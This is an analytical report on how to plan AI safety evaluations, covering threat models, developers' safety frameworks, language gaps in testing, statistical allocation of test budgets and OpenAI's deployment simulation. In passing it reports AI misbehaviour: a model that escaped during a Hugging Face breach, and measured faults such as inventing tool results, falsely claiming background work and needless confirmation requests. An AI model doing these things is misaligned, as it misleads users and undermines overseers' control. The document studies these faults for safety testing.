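Some researchers think fears about monoculture are exaggerated. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. An applicant whom one firm ranks second may be the next firm's first choice among those left. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 proof.) *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in one model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. The loss in the two-firm example was also small, at three percentage points.

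This is a good reply when people compete for a fixed number of places. It doesn't apply to medical advice or computer security, because one parent's wrong answer doesn't give another parent a right one. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when everyone uses one algorithm, which is another reason to test it early.

Deployers' own safeguards are a better reason for optimism, and the reach formula includes them. They help less if many deployers use the same third-party filter, or if a second copy of the model does the checking. Deployers can also switch models or send different requests to different ones, which limits the damage from a fault specific to one model but not from a mistake that most models make.

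A fault may still affect products after the model that has it loses its lead in the market. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a report on a workshop of economists, describes leading models as dominating for a few months before others displace them. But older models often kept their users, even on OpenRouter, where changing models is easy. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, the new model drew users mainly from the company's own Sonnet 3.5, with little or no immediate fall in demand for rivals' models. Since models from one company tend to share errors, users who switch this way may encounter the same fault again. Developers should therefore test each successor for faults found in earlier models, and keep testing old versions for as long as products depend on them.

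## Severe and overlooked uses that usage data miss

Counting users or requests, even across every product built on a model, gives almost no weight to rare uses that could do great harm. It also gives too little weight to people who are few in the data, missing from it, or badly served by the model.

A random sample of past conversations will almost certainly miss the one user in ten million who is planning an attack that could kill thousands. Attackers also have good reason to hide their purpose, or to stay out of the developer's records by running an open model themselves.

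Usage data can miss people with ordinary needs just as easily. Deaf customers, for example, would barely appear in the pharmacy chain's phone records. Poor service also keeps people out of the data. If the assistant answers poorly in Serbian, Serbian speakers will try it once and go back to asking relatives for help. The chain's records will then show little demand for Serbian, which evaluators could mistake for a reason not to test it.

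### Choosing tests by threat model

For rare and severe harms, planners can start from the harm and work backwards. A *threat model* describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, and which steps the AI would help with. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, builds evaluations for governments and AI organisations. Its *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* describes how to get from a threat model to a test. The company's paper *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) works through an example in which an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system, and fears that it could help software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure.

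1. **Fix the decision.** Experts will interpret the results for the official, who cares only about the coming year and about infrastructure in one jurisdiction.
2. **Name the harm and who could cause it.** The official decides to focus on insiders, meaning developers who already work for the organisations at risk.
3. **Write risk scenarios.** These are specific versions of the threat, with a kind of target and a time frame. If the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, nobody needs to write a nuclear scenario.
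4. **Find the capability that would make the most difference.** Insiders can already program and already know the target, so help with either adds little. The example settles on the ability to get from one system to others in the same network.
5. **Set a threshold.** This is the level at which the capability becomes dangerous. Here it could be the point at which standard security products would probably fail to notice.

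Most of the narrowing happens in step 4, where Gekker and colleagues look for capabilities that are a bottleneck for attackers, cover the hardest part of their work, or let them operate on a much larger scale. To see why bottlenecks come first, suppose an attack has three stages, and an unaided attacker has a 90%, 90% and 1% chance of completing them. The chance of completing all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.81%. A model that makes the first stage certain to succeed raises this to 0.9%, while a model that raises the last stage from 1% to 10% raises it to 8.1%, ten times the original. A planner who can fund only one test should therefore test whether the model helps with the last stage.

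A threshold should be easy to measure and closely tied to the threat, and experts who see the results should mostly agree on whether the model has crossed it. Irregular considers this agreement crucial because disagreement over a test's result does much more damage than disagreement while designing the test. Agreement can be hard to reach. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

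The test also has to measure the chosen capability rather than a related one. Gekker and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model can discover security flaws. If the flaw was in the training data, the model may only be recalling it. If the flaw is newer but already public, a model with internet access can look it up. Cutting off the internet prevents this but makes the test less realistic, since real attackers have internet access.

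Gekker and colleagues present their method as practitioners' advice and leave experimental validation to future work. Nobody has shown that it finds more dangerous capabilities than a less structured approach would. Its advantage is that each test has a stated reason that outsiders can challenge.

### What developers' safety frameworks cover

The largest developers have already done much of this narrowing in their published safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) each set out a list. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) summarises Google's list.

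| Framework | Main risk areas | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Each meets five criteria |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research and development | These are the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most |
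| Google, as described in February 2026 | Misuse (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation), automated AI research, misalignment | Capabilities in these areas could reach a level where the risk is severe |

OpenAI systematically tests a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI researches a second group of risks, including nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves, but does not test for them systematically.

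For now, Anthropic evaluates models' ability to automate research only in AI, though automated research could also be dangerous in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons. The company thinks current models are probably strongest at AI research and that this capability is easier to assess. Faster AI research could also bring on all the other threats sooner. Unlike the other two companies, Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks in this policy, though it handles some risks under other policies. It also asks for a strong argument that a model is safe, rather than fixing in advance which evaluations will show that the model has crossed a threshold.

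Whether a framework tracks a risk can determine whether a model needs stronger safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which meant that it needed stronger safeguards. A model equally good at manipulating people would not have triggered anything under the same framework, because manipulation isn't a tracked category.

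*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenAI's framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from published work into 24 categories. The framework prioritises some evaluation in three categories and none in the other 21, which include fraud, false information, overreliance on AI and unequal performance across groups. Even in the category that includes weapons, it doesn't call for tests on lethal autonomous weapons or powerful explosives. Coggins and colleagues also object to the framework's criteria, because a capability can do severe harm without being measurable, new or instantaneous.

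The figure of 21 overstates the gap in testing because it gives every category equal weight and includes some, such as rivalry between AI companies, that a developer can't test for by running a model through scenarios. The framework also calls for research on three of the 21. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for false statements, bias and other problems outside the framework. Their strongest criticism is that the framework has no specific guidance on safeguards for those other risks, so a bad test result doesn't lead to any particular action.

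A short list is defensible. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social effects. Tests of severe risks are expensive and need scarce experts, and a company that promised equally deep tests in 24 categories would probably do most of them badly. Safety experts were divided over OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework, and Fortune (2025) reported that some praised its clearer risk categories.

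A short list works well for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, but it isn't a complete test plan. OpenAI now works from more than one list. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026). The risks in the framework include harmful manipulation and loss of control, both of which the EU Code requires signatories to consider. Regulation has therefore led OpenAI to list at least one risk again after the company's own criteria had left it out.

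### Harm that depends on where people live

The severity of a harm also depends on where it happens. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A country with an annual GDP of $20 billion could lose a full year's output without reaching that dollar threshold. Ireri and colleagues propose a threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or a loss equal to 5% of the country's GDP, which would be $1 billion here. For the United States, 5% of GDP is around $1.5 trillion, far above OpenAI's threshold, so a developer that adopted the relative measure would do better to add it to the fixed dollar threshold than to replace it.

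Ireri and colleagues argue that most evaluators design their safety tests in Western settings and assume that the results apply elsewhere. Their method treats risk as a combination of a hazard, the vulnerability of the place and the number of people exposed. For example, an AI system might give a power company bad advice that leaves a region without electricity for a day. This would be expensive and inconvenient where hospitals and water pumps have backup generators, but it could kill people where they have none and mobile payments also fail. A test of the model's engineering knowledge would give the same score in both places.

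To keep the list manageable, they count only harms for which advanced AI is a necessary magnifier of an existing danger, and which arrive too suddenly for people and governments to cope in the ordinary way. They suggest four ways to find such harms:

- looking at how often similar events have happened before
- collecting experts' judgements by a fixed procedure
- writing out several possible futures
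- analysing how the controls on a whole system could fail

They adapt these methods to places with little money, poor internet access, few specialists, weak government or armed conflict.

Ireri and colleagues argue for such tests but don't show how often a model that passes in one region fails in another. On the risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals, they conclude that African conditions are more likely to expose faults that exist everywhere than to create new ones. A planner can therefore test for that risk by running existing scenarios under unfamiliar conditions.

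### A test in Serbian

Some direct evidence on language comes from Apertus, a family of open models led by the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. The first Apertus models were trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team tested version 1.5 by hand before release. They ran every test case in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian because it has comparatively little training data, uses a different alphabet (Cyrillic) and has many speakers in Switzerland.

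The models did worse in Serbian on three of the tests:

| Test | In the other four languages | In Serbian |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful health advice | Consistently warned the user | Did not consistently warn the user |
| A false claim that a private person had faced a lawsuit | Almost always rejected the claim | Did not reliably reject it |
| Requests for help with weapons | Refused more often | Refused less often |

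The team didn't think the weapons result made the models unsafe to release. It had also tested copies of the models with their tendency to refuse removed, and found that they gave no information beyond what was already on the web. This check is useful in any language because it shows whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or merely declines to share it.

The health result is more worrying because a parent who gets no warning may act on the answer. The team released the models anyway, arguing that they were better than other commonly used open models. That is a fair argument if Serbian speakers would otherwise use something worse, but it doesn't show that the advice is good enough. Instead of blocking the release, a developer could, for example, warn deployers or filter health questions in Serbian. Because the team published the result, a pharmacy chain with Serbian-speaking customers at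 least knows what to test before it uses the model.

The evidence is thin, since Xu and colleagues give no error rates for these tests and tried only one such language. The cause could be the alphabet, the shortage of training data or something else. Still, good results in German, French and Italian did not carry over to Serbian, so a planner shouldn't assume that results in a few large European languages will hold in others. Among the team's automated tests, one test of knowledge covered 45 languages, but no safety test covered more than eight.

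### Health, distress and other personal matters

Questions about health and emotional support aren't rare, but the broad labels in usage data can hide how serious some of them are, because the same label may cover both a request for a workout plan and a question about a child's overdose.

The way people ask also matters. To make their health tests realistic, Xu and colleagues wrote questions that took a harmful claim for granted. As an invented example, a parent might ask how much honey to give a three-month-old with a cough. Honey can cause botulism in babies, so a good answer has to correct the parent first. A model might pass an exam question on whether honey is safe for infants and still tell the parent how much to give.

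The Apertus team was open about the gaps in its testing. It had no specific tests of financial, legal or electoral advice, and it ran out of time to add INTIMA, a benchmark for companionship with AI. A general benchmark of harmful requests partly covered suicide and self-harm, but the team withheld the results of its own manual tests because it couldn't guarantee that the tests measured the right thing. These gaps left the least evidence on some of the uses where a single bad conversation could do the most damage.

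Developers' frameworks don't fill this gap, because they focus on catastrophes. Coggins and colleagues cite press reports of deaths allegedly linked to chatbots' persuasive abilities, including one about OpenAI's plans for parental controls after a teenager's suicide. Harms like these happen to one person at a time, so a search for sudden disasters with thousands of victims can easily miss them. A planner should therefore list uses that risk such harms as separate candidates, and ask someone who does the work, such as a crisis counsellor, to write the scenarios and judge the answers.

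### Threats that nobody imagined

A threat model can include only the threats its creators thought of. Irregular acknowledges that listing every threat in advance is often not feasible, and Ireri and colleagues make the same point about "unknown unknowns".

The break-in at Hugging Face shows that a developer can list a risk and still not foresee where the harm will start. Cybersecurity was already one of OpenAI's three tracked categories, but the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," he told reporters, as quoted in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its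 monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest.

Developers mostly respond by revising their threat models as they learn more, which is necessary but often happens only after something has surprised them. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 to match the threat more closely, and in August OpenAI said it would extend its approach beyond its existing framework.

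A developer can also reserve effort for threats it hasn't identified. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included a process for seeking out unknown risks. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the new criteria covered only threats that someone had already named and could measure. The objection is sound, because a risk that nobody can measure yet may be as dangerous as a measurable one. But the search for unknown risks needs a budget and a person in charge, or the developer will spend the reserved effort on tests with a clear result.

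Outsiders may notice threats that a company's own staff have missed. Anthropic must now state in its regular risk reports how it decides which catastrophic risks to assess. It has to get an outside review of a report only if its oversight trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers comment on the reasoning, the evidence and any disagreements. Anthropic could improve the process by also asking them which threats it left out.

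An easier check is to compare the test plan with lists of risks that other people wrote. Xu and colleagues marked each risk on two such lists, one from NIST and one from the industry group MLCommons, as fully evaluated, partly evaluated or not evaluated, and so documented the gaps on companionship and self-harm. These lists contain only risks that somebody has already described, so a planner still needs open-ended testing, with monitoring active during the tests.

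## Dividing a limited test budget among use cases

A planner who knows roughly how common each use is, and how much harm its failures could do, still has to decide how many tests to give each one. The planner could split the tests equally or in proportion to traffic. Survey statisticians have had a better method since the 1930s, but the resulting split depends on what the planner wants to estimate from the tests.

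### The quantity to estimate

Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of a model. A reasonable thing to compare is the average harm each would do per use:

expected harm = Σ (share of use × failure rate × severity)

The Σ means that the planner multiplies the three numbers for each use case and adds up the results.

- **Share of use** is the use case's fraction of all use, counted in whatever unit suits the decision, such as conversations or actions.
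- **Failure rate**, or *p*, is the fraction of occasions on which the system fails.
- **Severity** is the average harm per failure, on one scale for every use case.

The failure rate depends on the written definition of failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), about 6% of one model's answers were gibberish, while another model produced almost none. Counting gibberish as a failure would therefore raise the first model's failure rate by about six percentage points and barely change the second's.

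Severity is the average harm per failure, so it has to include the failures that hurt nobody. *R-BED* (2026) separates the chance that a failure leads to harm from the size of the harm when it does. If one in ten parents who get a wrong answer about cold remedies acts on it, and the average harm to those families is 200 units, the severity is 20. For systems that take actions, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) suggests considering how far an action reaches and whether anyone can reverse it. For example, a mistaken payment is less severe if the bank can recall it.

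Most safety tests leave out severity. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguished levels of severity, of which 14 gave a principled reason for their levels. The share of use is also easy to forget. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on scenarios about teenagers who had attempted suicide, and two models each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. They estimated that the potential harm from the ChatGPT model was about 14 times that from the Claude model, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. Failure rates alone would have missed this difference, although the estimates are rough and rely on assumed usage.

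### How many tests each use should get

The best split makes the estimate of expected harm as precise as possible. For now, we assume the shares and severities are known, so the tests only have to measure *p*.

1. With *n* tests of one use, the observed failure rate has a variance (its average squared error) of p(1−p)/n.
2. The sum multiplies that rate by share × severity, so the use adds (share × severity)² × p(1−p)/n to the variance of the total.
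3. Write *a* for share × severity × √(p(1−p)). The use then adds a²/n.
4. One more test of that use reduces the variance by a²/n − a²/(n+1), which is about a²/n².
5. If another test would help more in one use than in another, the planner should move a test there. The moves stop paying when a²/n² is the same for every use, which means that a/n is too.

So *n* should be proportional to *a*, or:

number of tests ∝ share × severity × √(p(1−p))

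This is the statistical method called Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, with severity added. The last term is largest when the system fails half the time, because those results are the least predictable. If tests differ in cost, *a* is also divided by the square root of the cost. For example, if a use needs a doctor to grade its answers and each test costs four times the usual amount, that use gets half as many tests as it otherwise would.

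Here is an invented budget of 10,000 tests for four uses. The failure rates are guesses that the planner makes beforehand.

| Use case | Share | *p* | Severity | Harm per 1,000 uses | Tests by traffic | Tests by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | 1% | 1 | 5.0 | 5,000 | 1,897 |
| General information | 45% | 0.5% | 1 | 2.3 | 4,500 | 1,210 |
| Health advice | 4.9% | 2% | 20 | 19.6 | 490 | 5,231 |
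| Acting in financial accounts | 0.1% | 5% | 200 | 10.0 | 10 | 1,662 |

For health advice, *a* is 0.049 × 20 × √(0.02 × 0.98), or 0.137. The four values of *a* add up to 0.262, so health advice gets 52% of the tests, although it makes up less than 5% of use.

Splitting the tests by traffic leaves ten for financial accounts. With a failure rate of 5%, the chance that all ten pass is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they do, the planner would record no harm from a use that accounts for over a quarter of the total. A single failure would suggest a failure rate of 10%, twice the true figure.

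The standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, shows how much the choice of split matters. The true total in this example is 36.9 per 1,000 uses.

| How the planner splits 10,000 tests | Standard error |
|---|---|
| By traffic | 15.1 |
| Equally, 2,500 each | 3.1 |
| By share × severity, ignoring *p* | 2.8 |
| By the full formula | 2.6 |

Splitting tests in proportion to traffic would take about 333,000 tests to match the formula's precision. An equal split does surprisingly well, and a planner who can't estimate the failure rates can leave them out of the formula and lose very little precision. Most of the improvement comes from giving severe uses enough tests.

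Gains on existing benchmarks are smaller because every question there has equal weight, so only the √(p(1−p)) term can improve the allocation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, grouped questions by how uncertain a smaller model was about them and used that model's consistency to estimate how variable the results would be in each group. This approach needed 22.9% fewer expert-graded answers on average than random sampling for the same precision. All four benchmarks had answers that a program could check, so the reduction may not carry over to open-ended advice.

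### When the tests find no failures

A clean result has a simple interpretation. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* tests in a row passing is (1−p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n. So if *n* tests find no failures, the planner can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*:

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
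|---|---|
| 10 | 30% (26% by the exact formula) |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

Drug regulators use the rule of three when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also works for subgroups, and that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The figure is an upper limit and shouldn't go into the harm formula as an estimate. For a language model, a subgroup could be the tests in one language. If 50 of the health tests are in Serbian and the model passes them all, its failure rate in Serbian could still be as high as 6%, however many English tests it passed.

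If a harm occurs once in a million requests, all 10,000 tests in the budget would together have a 1% chance of producing an example. A product that handles ten million such requests a day would produce about ten. Ordinary sampling before release can't establish that a failure is this rare.

Two methods reduce the number of tests needed to estimate rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each question was to produce a harmful answer, even if the model usually refused. They used the ten riskiest questions in a small test set to fit a line showing how the highest risk rises with the number of questions, then extended it to much larger numbers. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Because a forecast may be wrong by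 a factor of ten, it is more useful for spotting a problem than for ruling one out. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used importance sampling, which draws more heavily on likely failures and then corrects for the imbalance, and needed about a tenth as many samples. With that reduction, a test that would have needed three million samples would still need about 300,000.

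This arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Running one scenario 1,662 times shows how reliably the model handles that scenario but reveals little about how it will handle other customers' requests. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second are less certain because they also depend on which questions the evaluator happened to choose. NIST's *New Report*, which announces that work, compares a task about reading tables with a task about logical fallacies. Models averaged about 83% on both. On the table task, they performed more consistently on repeats of the same question but varied more between questions. To learn how a model does on tasks like reading tables,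 evaluators should therefore write more questions before adding repeats.

### When the inputs are wrong

Suppose the planner has underestimated the harm from financial actions by a factor of four. If the mistake is in *p* and the true value is 20%, this use should have received 2,678 tests instead of 1,662. If the mistake is in severity and the true value is 800, it should have received 4,436. The split is more sensitive to severity because severity enters the formula directly, while *p* appears under a square root.

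This helps because guesses at *p* can be very poor. On *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. A planner who used one model's rate to estimate the other's would be off by a factor of 25 in *p* but only 3.3 in √(p(1−p)).

A pilot round improves the guesses. The planner might run 200 tests of each use, estimate the four failure rates and divide the remaining 9,200 tests by the formula. But general information fails only 0.5% of the time, so there is a 37% chance that 200 tests find no failures. Putting *p* = 0 into the formula would then give that use no further tests. The planner can avoid this by adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to each use's results, which turns 0 out of 200 into 1 out of 202. Liu and colleagues add a fixed amount to the √(p(1−p)) term for a similar reason. *TS-Neyman* (2026) warns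 that a rule which follows early results too closely can also give too many tests to a group whose first few results happened to vary a lot.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, measured how much a pilot can reduce variance. Their method uses the pilot results from all the questions to improve the estimate for each one, then runs every question at least once more. Across 107 combinations of model and benchmark, it reduced the variance by an average of 12.8% when the budget was 8 runs per question and 33.6% when it was 64. Perfect knowledge of the failure rates would have reduced it by about 60%. They also fix the pilot's weight in the final average before they start, because the pilot's results determine how many runs follow and simply pooling all the runs could bias the result.

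A pass-or-fail pilot can't correct the severity estimates. These come from experts, claims records or surveys, and can be very uncertain even for familiar harms. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A planner can at least calculate the split with both a low and a high severity. In the worked example, financial actions get 195 tests if their severity is 20 and 6,659 if it is 2,000. With a range that wide, spending a week asking the bank what its past errors cost would probably be more useful than running another thousand tests.

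Some safety researchers object to estimating risk this way. Yu and colleagues cite Dobbe's argument that AI failures arise from interactions between people, organisations and software, so probabilities for separate parts can give false assurance. They reply that nuclear power and aviation have the same difficulty, and that engineers there still use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest sources of risk. This reasonably supports using the formula to divide tests, but gives little support for publishing "36.9" as a measurement of how harmful a model is.

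### When to use a pass-or-fail limit

The sum treats all harms as interchangeable, so enough slightly better coding answers could make up for a disaster. Few people would accept that trade for a harm that kills thousands. The sum is also not useful when nobody can say how severe a rare harm would be, because the choice of severity then decides the result. For example, a use case might make up one in a million requests and fail 1% of the time. With a severity of 100,000, it adds 1 unit of harm per 1,000 uses, which hardly affects the total of 36.9. With a severity of 10 million, it adds 100, more than everything else combined.

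For harms like this, the planner should take the use out of the sum and set a pass-or-fail limit for it. Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at technology companies, note in *From More to Better* that rare but damaging failures may be enough to block a launch even when average quality improves. The law offers one possible threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk in terms of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

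Expected harm can still help in setting the limit. Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attacks a year by the chance of success and the harm per successful attack. They calculate this with and without AI and take the difference. They applied the method to cyberattacks, using their own illustrative guesses for many of the inputs, but found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any number.

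A limit on the failure rate also determines how many tests are needed. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the planner needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, and should reserve them before dividing the rest of the budget by the formula. If the concern is a determined attacker, a few serious attempts by experts would reveal more than thousands of random requests, and one successful attack would be enough to fail the model.

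### Skipping tests that can't change anything

The formula gives the most precise total for a given budget, but the decision may not depend on that total. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) defines the *value of information* in a batch of tests as the reduction in expected loss from choosing a repair after seeing the results instead of before. If the best choice is the same whatever the results, the value of information is zero.

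Suppose a bank could have an employee approve every payment its assistant makes, at a cost of $8 per payment. Approval catches every wrong payment, and a wrong payment costs $200 on average, so approval is worthwhile if *p*, the share of payments that are wrong, is above 4%. The bank thinks there is a 70% chance that *p* is 2% and a 30% chance that it is 10%.

- **Without testing**, the average *p* is 4.4%, so the expected loss is $8.80 per payment. The bank pays for approval, at $8.
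- **With a perfect test**, the bank has a 70% chance of learning that it can skip approval and lose $4 per payment, and a 30% chance of learning that it should pay the $8. The average is $5.20.

Knowing *p* is therefore worth $2.80 per payment, or $28,000 over 10,000 payments. A real test can give a wrong result, so it is worth less. If a regulator requires approval anyway, the test is worth nothing for this decision.

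The same check could change the worked budget. Coding gets 1,897 tests because they make the total more precise. If the developer is sure that the coding failure rate is between 0.5% and 2%, and would release the model at any rate in that range, those tests can't affect the release. They may still be worth running if they would help engineers repair a fault. Chou and colleagues make this distinction using the example of a debugging test, which can help developers fix a weakness even if it doesn't affect whether they launch the model. Its value depends on whether anyone has time to act on the result. In Zhang and Esposito's model, a team that can't make any repairs gains nothing from evaluation, but a team that can make one repair benefits from learning which of two faults is worse.

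Planners can also save money by skipping tests whose results they may be able to predict from cheap early tests or from scores on other benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used data on older models to predict new models' remaining benchmark scores from ten known ones. For GPT-4.1, half of the predictions were within 2.4 points of the actual scores. If a buyer needs a score of at least 70 and the prediction is 90, running the benchmark is unlikely to change the purchase. Predictions based on older models will miss a fault that only the new model has, so this method suits tests of general ability better than tests for harm.

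## Testing a new model on conversations from its predecessor

A developer whose current model has millions of users can test the next one on a random sample of their real conversations, without listing use cases. The new model replies to the users' messages, and the developer counts how often the replies go wrong. OpenAI calls this *deployment simulation* and announced it in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

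A random sample includes odd uses that no planner would have thought of. But it also allocates tests in proportion to traffic, so financial accounts got only ten of the 10,000 tests in the worked example. Automatic grading partly offsets this by allowing much larger samples. In 700,000 conversations, a use with 0.1% of the traffic would appear about 700 times.

### The five steps

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether a child can take two cold remedies together. The old model asks how old the child is, and the parent answers "seven".

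1. **Sample past conversations.** The developer picks users' messages at random from recent traffic. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message, here "seven", and deletes everything after it.
2. **Regenerate the next reply.** The new model answers the parent in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. **Audit for new faults.** An automated system searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the developer's list.
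4. **Predict rates.** The developer adds any new faults to the list, fixes the grading instructions for each fault and counts. If 30 of 100,000 replies contain an invented fact, it predicts 30 per 100,000 after release.
5. **Check after release.** The developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model. It looks for important faults missing from the list, then checks whether each rate moved in the predicted direction and how close the prediction came.

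Few safety tests make predictions that can turn out wrong in this way.

The simulation covers only one reply, so it can't show what the parent would have asked next. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

### How OpenAI tested the method

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved unsafe or disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine included inventing tool results, claiming to work in the background and asking for needless confirmation.

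The team compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. The first was to use OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The set covered nine of the content categories. The second was to assume that each fault would be as common as it was with the previous model.

For GPT-5.4, the team registered its predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The team therefore made its final predictions without knowing the outcome, but it didn't make all of them before the release. The predictions for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

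### What the simulation got right

When a fault became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts. The cases were pooled from three changes of model. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the prompts couldn't predict a direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. The simulation is probably better at predicting direction, but 13 cases are too few to show by how much. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the sizeable changes.

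Results on difficult prompts can mislead because a new model may do worse than its predecessor on them but better in ordinary use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on difficult prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. In real use, such failures fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies. The simulation had predicted a decrease.

The simulation also predicts actual rates, as these examples for GPT-5.4 show:

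| Fault, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Williams and colleagues measure error by dividing the larger of the predicted and real rates by the smaller. The prediction for hateful content was off by a factor of about 1.6. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some faults are always far more common than others, so the previous model's rates would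 presumably also correlate strongly with the real rates, which makes the 0.91 less impressive.

### No overall gain over assuming no change

The team's main hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than simply reusing GPT-5.2's. The results didn't support it. For each fault, the team scored a predicted rate *p* against *K* cases in *N* real replies:

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] ÷ N

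A lower loss means the prediction made the real count less surprising. The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average loss was slightly higher.

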